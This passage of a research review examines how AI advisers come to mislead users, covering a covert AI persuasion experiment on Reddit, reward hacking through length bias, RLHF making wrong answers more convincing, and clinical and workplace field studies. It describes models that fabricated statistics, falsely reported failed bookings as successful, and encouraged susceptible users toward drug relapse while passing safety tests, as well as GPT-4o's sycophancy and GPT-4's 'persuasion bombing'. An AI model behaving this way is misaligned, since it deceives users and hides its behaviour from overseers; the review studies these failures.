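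Members found out only because the researchers told the moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Many members were furious. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publishing the results, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. As criticism grew, the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. In May its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that Reddit would do more to verify that its users were human.

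Nobody seems to have measured members' trust in AI, in researchers or in one another before and after the announcement. The angry replies are poor evidence of how most members reacted, because untroubled members had little reason to post. The anger also had several causes. Members objected that nobody had asked for their consent and that the accounts had impersonated victims of abuse, and they might have objected just as strongly if humans had written everything the accounts posted.

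In the laboratory experiments, participants who saw DISARM's flags knew which adviser to blame. But on r/changemyview, the AI had looked like any other member, so once people found out, they had reason to doubt everyone, including a real survivor telling a true story. A chatbot's manipulation could therefore lower trust in people as well as in AI.

The forum's public records might supply part of the missing measurement. If members became warier of strangers after 26 April 2025, comments relying on personal experience should since have earned fewer deltas relative to those relying on argument alone. Changes in the forum's topics or in who stayed could produce the same pattern, so a survey would have been better.

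## Measurements of AI models: what training on user approval rewards

The advisers in the DISARM experiment and on r/changemyview misled people because researchers had set them up to do so. A model can pick up similar habits without being set up to mislead if its developers reward it for answers that people like. This is the slow version of the cycle's fourth link, in which users' reactions to one version of an adviser shape the next. Measurements of trained models provide evidence of which behaviors approval rewards, but little evidence of why people approve.

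### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text and to imitate good answers. Preference training comes next, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It can then give any answer a score.
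3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Developers use a reward model because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. Training directly improves only the score that the reward model gives. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out that this score can differ from a hurried person's judgment of the answer, and that both can differ from whether the answer is correct.

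A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose that raters who compare two equally accurate answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores *r* into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

To predict a 60% preference, the reward model must score the longer answer higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Developers usually also penalise the language model for drifting from its original behaviour. If *β* is the strength of that penalty, the best-scoring strategy multiplies the original odds of a long answer by

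e^(0.41/*β*) = 1.5^(1/*β*)

In this example, training with a *β* of 0.1 raises the model's share of long answers from 50% to 98%, even though raters preferred the short answer in two comparisons out of five. The model becomes no more accurate, because long and short answers are right equally often. A stronger penalty, with a *β* of 0.5, would hold the share of long answers to 69%.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without getting better at what the score was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, above all length, as the most common form. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises the classic result by Singhal and colleagues, who trained chat models with a reward that depended only on length. This reproduced most of the apparent improvement from ordinary preference training.

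### Length and style in people's votes

Votes on public "arenas" show how far people favour long answers. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by their wins. Analysts adjust for style by adding the difference in length or formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a model gets less credit for wins that its style would predict. When LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena (now Arena), first did this, Llama 3.1 405B rose to third place on hard questions. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later analysis by LMArena, gives length a coefficient of 0.238, about eight times that of headings. The site also found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

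Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes by people in the middle of a conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival (very roughly 1,500 words) won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%; the rest were presumably ties. After Scale AI adjusted for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

Scale AI's users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they read the delay as a sign of careful thought. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports a similar result from an arena that sometimes replayed stored answers, which appeared all at once instead of gradually. These instant answers lost votes, with a penalty of about 19 percentage points for answers under 300 characters, though with a wide margin of error, and 48 points for answers over 1,500. Both groups of users were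 responding to something other than the reasons in the answers. The arena's voters may have taken a sudden page of text for a canned reply.

The largest recent analysis finds a much weaker preference for length. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It compared answers in standard deviations, a measure of how much pairs of answers typically differ. After accounting for formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which raises an even chance to 52%. One standard deviation more bold text raised the odds by 11.0%, and the same increase in vocabulary variety raised them by 16.8%.

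Small effects can still change a ranking substantially. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for all the features they measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. But the adjusted ranking did not demonstrably match outside tests of ability any better. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case the adjustment penalises completeness.

Experts' votes have the same weakness. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyse 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than the two safety scores did, though clinicians have good reason to value clarity and completeness. The model they preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, which came second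 from last, failed in 6.8%. DeepSeek-Chat came third and failed least often (5.0%), so preference wasn't simply the reverse of safety. The models also answered different mixtures of cases, so these figures can't rank them by safety.

None of these results shows that distrust of unexplained answers caused models to elaborate. The votes record which answer people chose, but not whether they doubted the other one. Voters may have found the longer answer more useful or merely more impressive. Most of the losing answers probably contained some explanation too, in which case few votes compared an unexplained answer with an explained one. To show that distrust was the cause, researchers would have to measure how much voters trusted each answer and show that this accounted for their choices.

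### Correcting the bias

Developers have known about length bias for years, and they can correct for it in the reward model, the data or the tests they use to compare models. One such test is AlpacaEval, in which a model judges the answers. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

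The bias in reward models no longer always runs in the expected direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, measuring how often each scored a right answer above a wrong one. These are the percentages before and after a correction for length:

| Reward model | Right answer short: before, after | Right answer long: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5, 45.8 | 83.7, 46.6 |
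| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3, 78.9 | 67.5, 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9, 84.5 | 71.0, 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2, 81.9 | 56.2, 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2, 75.3 | 67.7, 69.8 |

DeBERTa had the familiar bias toward long answers. It did well only when the right answer was long, and after the correction it did slightly worse than chance, so its apparent skill had come from that bias. The other four did better when the right answer was *short*. Their developers may have overcorrected for length, though that is a guess. For three of those four, the correction recovered most or much of the lost accuracy on long answers with almost no loss on short ones. Mathematics is a favourable case because right answers are easy to define.

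Changing the training data has had more modest results. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced several stylistic biases to the data, in which the answers people chose had certain features more often than those they rejected. Further training on examples designed to counter this pattern reduced the reward models' average miscalibration by 6.9%.

There is some evidence that people want shorter answers to simple requests, but none that people have come to prefer shorter answers in general. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites work in which people found shorter replies about as helpful as longer ones for most queries. For timers and reminders, however, they found a bare confirmation the least helpful reply, probably because "OK" doesn't tell the user whether the assistant set the timer for ten minutes or two. In a small study of health questions, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025),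 participants tended to skim an AI's longer answers but said they valued them.

In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), models often used more words than necessary even when explicitly told to be concise.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Longer answers take users more time to read, but it would be more serious if training on approval made wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen and colleagues tested whether it does. In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

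The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, which is roughly how people had checked programs in a pilot study. They then hired 35 people to judge answers and ten students to judge programs. Evaluators had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program. They didn't know whether the answer or program came from the model before or after preference training.

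| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they hadn't become careless.

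The model argued for its wrong answers even before this training, so the training made its arguments more persuasive and didn't just add explanations. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as his reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

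This is the strongest evidence for one step in the approval loop, that training can make wrong answers more convincing. But the models were small even for 2024, and three minutes is far too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. Users who have more time or can look up the statistics might do better. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the problem is not inherent in training by reward. However, developers can reward correctness only where they know the right answers, and they don't for much of the advice people ask for.

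Developers may not notice the change, because they too judge models partly by reading their outputs. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own programming model.

### Training on users' thumbs

Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down have just told the model about their lives, so it has more information it can use to win their approval than it has with paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B over several rounds on such clicks from users simulated by other language models.

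In one setting, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted this. After training, the assistant claimed that bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

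Few real users would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues also trained the chatbot on a population in which only 2% did. It still learned to encourage the susceptible users, whom it recognised from descriptions of their character, and gave the others proper advice. A simple calculation helps explain this. Suppose encouragement earns one point from a susceptible user and loses one point with anybody else. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose 0.96 points per conversation on average, whereas one that encouraged only the susceptible would gain 0.02, because no other user's rating would count against it.

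Such a model is hard to detect because most users never see it behave harmfully. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity. Remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved test scores but did little to change the therapist chatbot's behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead.

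The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but it doesn't measure how users' clicks have changed any commercial chatbot. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They also described the susceptible users to the chatbot in terms that implied gullibility, though they report that the result held without this. They found similar effects in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The booking assistant is more relevant to the cycle. Its users penalised an honest admission because they didn't like the news, and they couldn't see that the pleasant answer was false, so their ratings rose as the assistant became less honest.

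### The GPT-4o update

A milder case occurred in a deployed chatbot a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version's answers were aimed at pleasing users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

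The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, says the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the evaluation and user results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

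The episode supports the claim that approval signals can change the behaviour of an AI adviser in real use. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of approval signals can't be isolated, and OpenAI presented its diagnosis as an early assessment. The episode also involved agreement and flattery rather than added reasons, and nothing in either account suggests that users' distrust of bare answers caused it.

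The withdrawal worked somewhat like a damping loop, since user feedback probably helped to cause the problem and then helped to end it. OpenAI says that it acted after two days of monitoring usage and internal signals, including user feedback. A click just after an answer records how pleasant the answer was, but after a few days of use, people may have begun to notice that the model praised everything. OpenAI said that it would give long-term satisfaction more weight, and that behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a release.

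### Advisers with something to gain

These cases might suggest that a model will exploit any opening its situation offers. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested this with a game that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982. An adviser knows a number *ω* between 0 and 1 and sends the user a message, which costs nothing and which the user can't verify. The user then chooses an action *a*. Each side loses by the square of the distance from what it wants:

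user's loss = (*a* − *ω*)²

adviser's loss = (*a* − *ω* − *b*)²

The bias *b* is how far above the true value the adviser wants the user to act. For example, a mechanic might know how worn a customer's brakes are and want her to act as if the wear were 0.12 greater. If she believed any number he gave, he would add 0.12, but if she knew this and subtracted it, he would have a reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that only vague messages can be credible in this situation. With a bias of 0.12, the most the mechanic can credibly tell her is whether the wear is above or below 0.26. When the wear is exactly 0.26, he wants her to act on 0.38, which is halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.13 and 0.63, so he has no reason to prefer either message.

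Eight language models played the adviser and sent 39,569 messages, which were much more informative than the theory predicts. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the theoretical best. (The averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which too often ignored the required format.) Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference. Ignorance doesn't fully explain this, because the four reasoning models often stated a correct range when told how many ranges the theory allows. They did so in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias.

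The models' precision is evidence against assuming that they become strategically vague whenever their interests differ from the user's. Hasani Balyani and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence of honesty, because vagueness wouldn't have helped the models. The "user" was a statistical program that had learned how each model's messages related to the truth. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser lost about 0.014 per message by being precise and would have lost about 0.050 with the vague strategy.

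Another reason for caution is that the models typically reported the true number plus their bias, so if the wear was 0.50, they reported 0.62. The program could learn to subtract the difference, but a customer who believed the report would do exactly what the mechanic wanted. The messages were also mostly bare numbers, so the experiment can't show whether a biased adviser would offer slanted reasons. In a more natural setting, models have readily followed their operator's interest, as with the sponsored flights in the study by Wu and colleagues.

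### What developers ask of advice

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for their models' behavior that address habits that training on user approval can encourage. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec call for answers that are thorough but efficient and not sycophantic. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models states that Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It treats any influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign of manipulation.

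A test of whether a model discloses its aims is well suited to unexplained answers. A one-word reply to a simple question passes because there is nothing to hide, while a long, well-argued recommendation fails if its real purpose is to earn the operator a commission. But a model that has learned to argue convincingly for wrong answers could also pass, because it may have no hidden aim to disclose, and someone would still have to check whether its arguments were true.

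Such rules are also only one of the influences on a model in training. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI considered several things when choosing its reward signals, including agreement with the Model Spec, correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

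## Field studies and surveys: what users do and say outside the laboratory

In most experiments, people have to look at the AI's answer and lose little if they follow a bad one. At work they may be too busy to look, and a mistake can harm a patient or leave a shop without stock. Field studies show what people do with unexplained answers (the cycle's third link) under these conditions, though researchers can seldom control who receives which answers. Surveys cover many more people but mostly record what they say they do.

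### Radiologists and unexplained results

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they observed for more than 500 hours and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had an AI tool with good published results, but the tools gave answers without explaining them. One circled possible nodules, small growths that may be cancer, on chest scans. Another marked suspicious tissue on mammograms. The third used X-rays of children's hands to give a "bone age", which helps doctors decide whether to treat a child who is growing slowly.

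The radiologists made their own judgement first and then looked at the AI's. In all three departments the two disagreed more often than not, and because the tool gave no reasons, the disagreement made the radiologists less sure of themselves. What they did about it depended on the department:

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| How unsure they were before seeing the AI's result | Very | Very | Not very |
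| What they could check it against | Several series of detailed scans, often earlier scans too | Mammograms, earlier images, medical records | One X-ray and a textbook |
| What they usually did when it disagreed | Investigated, and often changed their minds | Glanced at the spot and dismissed it | Looked again and kept their own answer |

The lung radiologists checked each circle the tool drew by zooming in, scrolling through neighbouring images, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. The tool circled three spots that one radiologist had not flagged. He examined them, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another overruled the tool because two of its circles marked bits of bone that can look like nodules, and checking made him more confident in his diagnosis. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a colleague messaged and then telephoned the technician, and set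 the case aside while she waited.

Breast radiologists each saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on a case, so one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to the day. One radiologist couldn't see why the tool had marked some specks of calcium and not others that looked identical to her. After years of checking marks that turned up nothing, most of her colleagues considered the tool just another step to get through.

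Estimating bone age was an easier task, and the radiologists had expected a computer to be good at it. But their textbook showed one standard hand X-ray for each year of age, while the tool reported ages such as 11 years and 8 months, and they couldn't work out how it arrived at the months. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, and the tool put it closer to 10. She checked the boy's X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her estimate.

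Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people investigate an unexplained answer when it might settle a real doubt, when they have time, and when they have rich evidence to compare it with. This is plausible, but the three departments also differed in the disease, the tool and the images, so the study can't separate these causes. The lung department does show that skilled people can regularly use unexplained answers by looking for reasons themselves.

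The findings from the other two departments are harder to interpret. Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the frustration there largely to the lack of explanations, but the breast radiologists also complained that the tool kept marking harmless tissue. Explaining these false alarms would not have corrected them. In the bone-age department, one radiologist wondered whether she was the one who didn't know how to read bone ages. An unexplained disagreement can evidently lower a user's trust in herself as well as in the AI.

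The algorithm behind the bone-age tool could have produced maps of the areas that mattered most to each result, but the hospital had not installed that feature. A leader of AI research at the hospital thought users didn't need explanations as long as they could see that a tool performed well. Two departments mostly ignored well-tested tools, which is evidence against his view, although the lung department supports it.

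Nobody knows whether the departments that ignored their tools were wrong to do so, because the radiologists rarely learned what happened to patients in the long run. In one case, a breast radiologist called a patient back because of a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague who looked at the new images judged it benign. The tool may have been right, but the radiologists did not treat a missing mark as a reason to leave a suspicious spot alone. This is another form of the lost-learning problem, since they saw the AI's answer every time but seldom found out whether it was correct.

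The cycle could not have reached its fourth link at Urbanside in any case, because American regulators did not allow an approved diagnostic tool to keep learning from use. The radiologists' reactions therefore had no effect on the tool's answers during the study.

### When people can see how an algorithm works

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found that employees at a large fashion company followed an algorithm less readily when they could see how it worked. This suggests that missing reasons are not the main obstacle to following an algorithm. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

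Employees called allocators decided how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of their decisions, they received a recommendation from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model whose workings they couldn't follow, which used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

In an invented example, a shop sold 4, 6 and then 11 of a handbag over three weeks, and the formula gives those weeks weights of one-sixth, one-third and one-half. It recommends about eight bags. An allocator can do the calculation herself, see that the 11 accounts for most of the result, and decide that the 11 was a fluke. If the machine-learning model recommends eight, she can't break down the recommendation this way.

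The allocators accepted more of the recommendations they couldn't interpret. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue. Brown gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 employees, ten of them decision-makers, to find out why, and offer two explanations. The first is "overconfident troubleshooting", in which allocators made up stories about why the formula had produced a number and overruled it based on those stories. The second is that the allocators knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and took this as a sign that it was sound.

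The second explanation weakens the experiment as evidence about opacity, because the two algorithms differed in more than how easy they were to understand. One also had colleagues' approval and used more data, and an allocator could reasonably count both in its favour. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of peer involvement and a model that nobody could interrogate. A cleaner test would give everyone recommendations from the same model and the same information about who built it, but show only some people how it worked.

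Even so, the result is a useful contrast with the laboratory experiments, where explanations nearly always made people agree with the AI more. Those explanations were mostly paragraphs of argument for the answer. The formula at Tapestry showed accurately how the system had reached its number, which let everyone see how crude the method was. If this is why the allocators rejected it, a developer who wants people to follow an AI's advice would do better with a persuasive paragraph than with an accurate description of the method.

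The allocators and the lung radiologists both questioned the AI. A radiologist could look at the spot on the scan, but an allocator who suspected a fluke often had only her own explanation of why the handbags had sold.

IESE Business School describes a study of seven sales campaigns at the fashion retailer Zara, whose managers could overrule a pricing tool. They tended to depart from its advice when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara then began to show them the revenue from their decisions in a form that was easier to interpret. The managers who had overruled the tool most began to follow it more. Zara gave them feedback on outcomes, not an explanation of the tool's reasoning, and this seems to have worked as a damping loop that reduced overruling.

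### What clinicians say they want

Interviews with clinicians help explain why the radiologists asked for reasons in some cases and not in others. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units in 2024. They conclude that senior clinicians may want explanations mainly when the AI's output differs from what they expected or gives them new information. Junior staff may want explanations more often because they are still learning.

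The study's cautious wording on this point is justified. Only two of the 14 participants mentioned that clinicians' experience affects the need for explanations, and none of the decision tools the participants had used were AI-driven. The study's two scenarios also contained only correct alerts.

The behavior of radiologists at Urbanside is better evidence for the same idea. When the AI agreed with them, they were pleased and moved on without wondering why it agreed. Users of the fake dating site behaved in much the same way when they got the matches they expected.

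Asking for reasons only after a disagreement saves time, but it misses the mistakes that the user and the AI share. If a clinician and an AI each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are unrelated, then out of 100 cases they will disagree on 32 and agree on the wrong answer in 4. If the same things tend to mislead them both, they will disagree less and share more errors. If they shared all 20 errors, they would never disagree, so she would never ask for reasons.

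Rahman and colleagues also found that accurate predictions mattered more to clinicians than accurate explanations. Their scenarios used a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Each alert came with two lists of contributing factors, which were produced by different methods and did not match. In one scenario, only one list began with the vital sign that had set off the alarm. The mismatch bothered the clinicians less than one might expect, because they would examine the patient whichever list they believed. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great".

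Users need very little trust to act on an alert of this kind, since they can check it by walking to the bedside. They need more to follow a recommendation to give a particular drug. One of the doctors said he would trust the system's advice on which patients to see first, but not on which drug or dose to give them.

Two other interview studies describe trust as something clinicians build in stages. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed a mock-up to 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. The mock-up displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. Participants wanted explanations that pointed to something they could do for the patient, and they stressed that social circumstances were central to their own assessments of risk. Besides persuading,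 an explanation here lets a social worker see that the model has left out what she knows about the patient's life.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out an AI on made-up patients. The AI predicted which of four conditions, such as depression or panic disorder, a patient needed treatment for. The psychologists first tried to make sense of the output, then considered what could go wrong, and finally decided whether to rely on it and for what. They were willing to use the AI to screen patients before an interview, provided it flagged any risk of suicide. They also wanted regular evidence that it was still working well.

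Two features of the display helped them trust it: a picture of how uncertain the prediction was and a list of the evidence for *and against* it. A display designed only to persuade people would leave out the evidence against. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, giving reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance among people who trusted it too much, so some of the trust gained by this kind of explanation may be justified.

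Rahman and colleagues infer that explanations matter most when a clinician is new to a tool, and less once she has seen it work. If they are right, unexplained answers do the most damage at the beginning, which is also when, under Denrell's model, a few bad results bias people most. But all three studies used prototypes in sessions too short for trust to grow, so they record only how clinicians expect it to grow. Clinicians' wish for explanations is also weak evidence that explanations would improve their decisions. In the laboratory, physicians diagnosed skin conditions no better with written explanations than with predictions alone.

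### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

The closest field evidence for the loop of persuasion under challenge comes from a study at the Boston Consulting Group, described in Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Consultants used GPT-4 to analyse the brands of a fictitious clothing company and recommend one for investment. The researchers, who included Katherine Kellogg from the retail study and Hila Lifshitz from the radiology study, examined how GPT-4 responded when consultants tried to validate its output by asking for clarification, questioning its reasoning or pointing out inconsistencies.

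Published accounts give different numbers of participants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, writes of 244 consultants, while Walsh writes of 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's answers. Neither explains how the figures are related, but most likely 244 took part and the 72, about 30%, were among them. Walsh also reports 4,339 prompts. This count may cover all 244 consultants, since it would average about 18 prompts each, whereas 72 people would have written about 60 each, which is a lot for one task. If the 72 were part of the 244, roughly seven in ten consultants never tried to validate GPT-4's answers, at least not in the conversation.

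The researchers sorted GPT-4's tactics into the three kinds of appeal in Aristotle's rhetoric:

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did when challenged |
|---|---|
| To its own credibility (*ethos*) | Apologised for errors but treated them as minor, made a show of its calculations, or blamed the user for not supplying data |
| To logic (*logos*) | Compared figures, quoted precise-looking numbers, and reframed its analysis to support the same conclusion |
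| To emotion (*pathos*) | Agreed with the consultant's remarks, echoed their wording, wrote of what "we" were doing, and expressed confidence in the result |

The researchers also describe three stages in how GPT-4 responded when consultants challenged it. At the first challenge, it produced more statistics and information to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it combined all three kinds of appeal. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, users also received large volumes of data and analysis they had not requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

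As far as these accounts show, nobody had told GPT-4 to behave like this. This is the study's main advantage over the laboratory experiments, in which the advisers were told to argue for a wrong answer or pursue a hidden aim. The study is also the best evidence that users' challenges can change an adviser's behaviour within a conversation, which is the quick version of the cycle's fourth link.

How bad the change was depends on what counts as persuasion. A consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify its recommendation is asking for figures and arguments, which would count as appeals to logic under the coding scheme. Some of the recorded persuasion may therefore have been reasons that a doubtful user ought to get. Separating reasons from pressure would require checking whether the figures were real and relevant to the objection. Apologising for an error while keeping the conclusion that depended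 on it is much harder to defend, and so is blaming the user.

It also matters whether GPT-4's recommendation was wrong, because an adviser that argues harder for a wrong recommendation does more harm than one that defends a reasonable choice. Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the task had a correct answer, and remarks that a business student might also defend his analysis against a professor. But the task may have had one. In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, published an experiment at the same firm with what seems to be the same task. They had designed it to have a right answer that GPT-4 would tend to miss, and consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find it than those who worked alone.

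These accounts are not enough to show that harder challenges *cause* stronger persuasion. Consultants chose when to challenge an answer, and those who challenged hardest may have received the weakest answers. Persistent challengers also had longer conversations, which gave more tactics time to appear. An experimenter could test the claim by continuing the same conversation many times from a fixed point, sometimes with a challenge and sometimes with a neutral request of the same length.

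Downes also points out that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4. Later models have erred in both directions. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT too ready to agree with users, while the GPT-5 adviser in the experiments by Jones and colleagues never conceded a point, though it had been told not to concede. How a chatbot reacts to a challenge seems to depend a good deal on how its developers train and instruct it.

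Neither Walsh nor Stackpole reports any measure of the consultants' trust before or after the exchanges, so the second half of the loop, in which users notice the pressure and come to distrust the adviser, remains untested. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told Walsh that a user may be persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. A user persuaded by GPT-4 would probably trust it more, while one who was worn down might accept this answer and resent the next. A record of acceptance wouldn't distinguish between the two.

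The researchers advise employees to check facts outside the chat and to ask the model for neutral, academic replies instead of confident narratives. They also suggest that companies use separate AI systems to criticise the model's output. Checking facts outside the chat is the soundest of these suggestions because it doesn't depend on how any language model responds to criticism.

### Trust and use in surveys

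Surveys from 2025 show people using AI more while trusting it less, or at least not very much. The broadest, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between late 2024 and early 2025. About 66% used AI regularly, and 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed before ChatGPT came out, trust had fallen as use grew.

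The trend is sharper among programmers. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for them, asks its users every year whether they use AI tools and how much they trust the accuracy of the output:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools or plan to | 76% | 84% |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust it | 31% | 46% |

About 49,000 people answered in 2025. They had chosen to take part, so they may not be typical of programmers.

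These figures don't necessarily contradict the lost-learning loop, in which people who distrust an adviser stop using it. Programmers can run a piece of code and see whether it works, so their low trust may just mean that they test the output before relying on it, as the tit-for-tat players in *Trust or Check?* do. Many people also use AI at work because their employer expects it, whatever they think of the answers.

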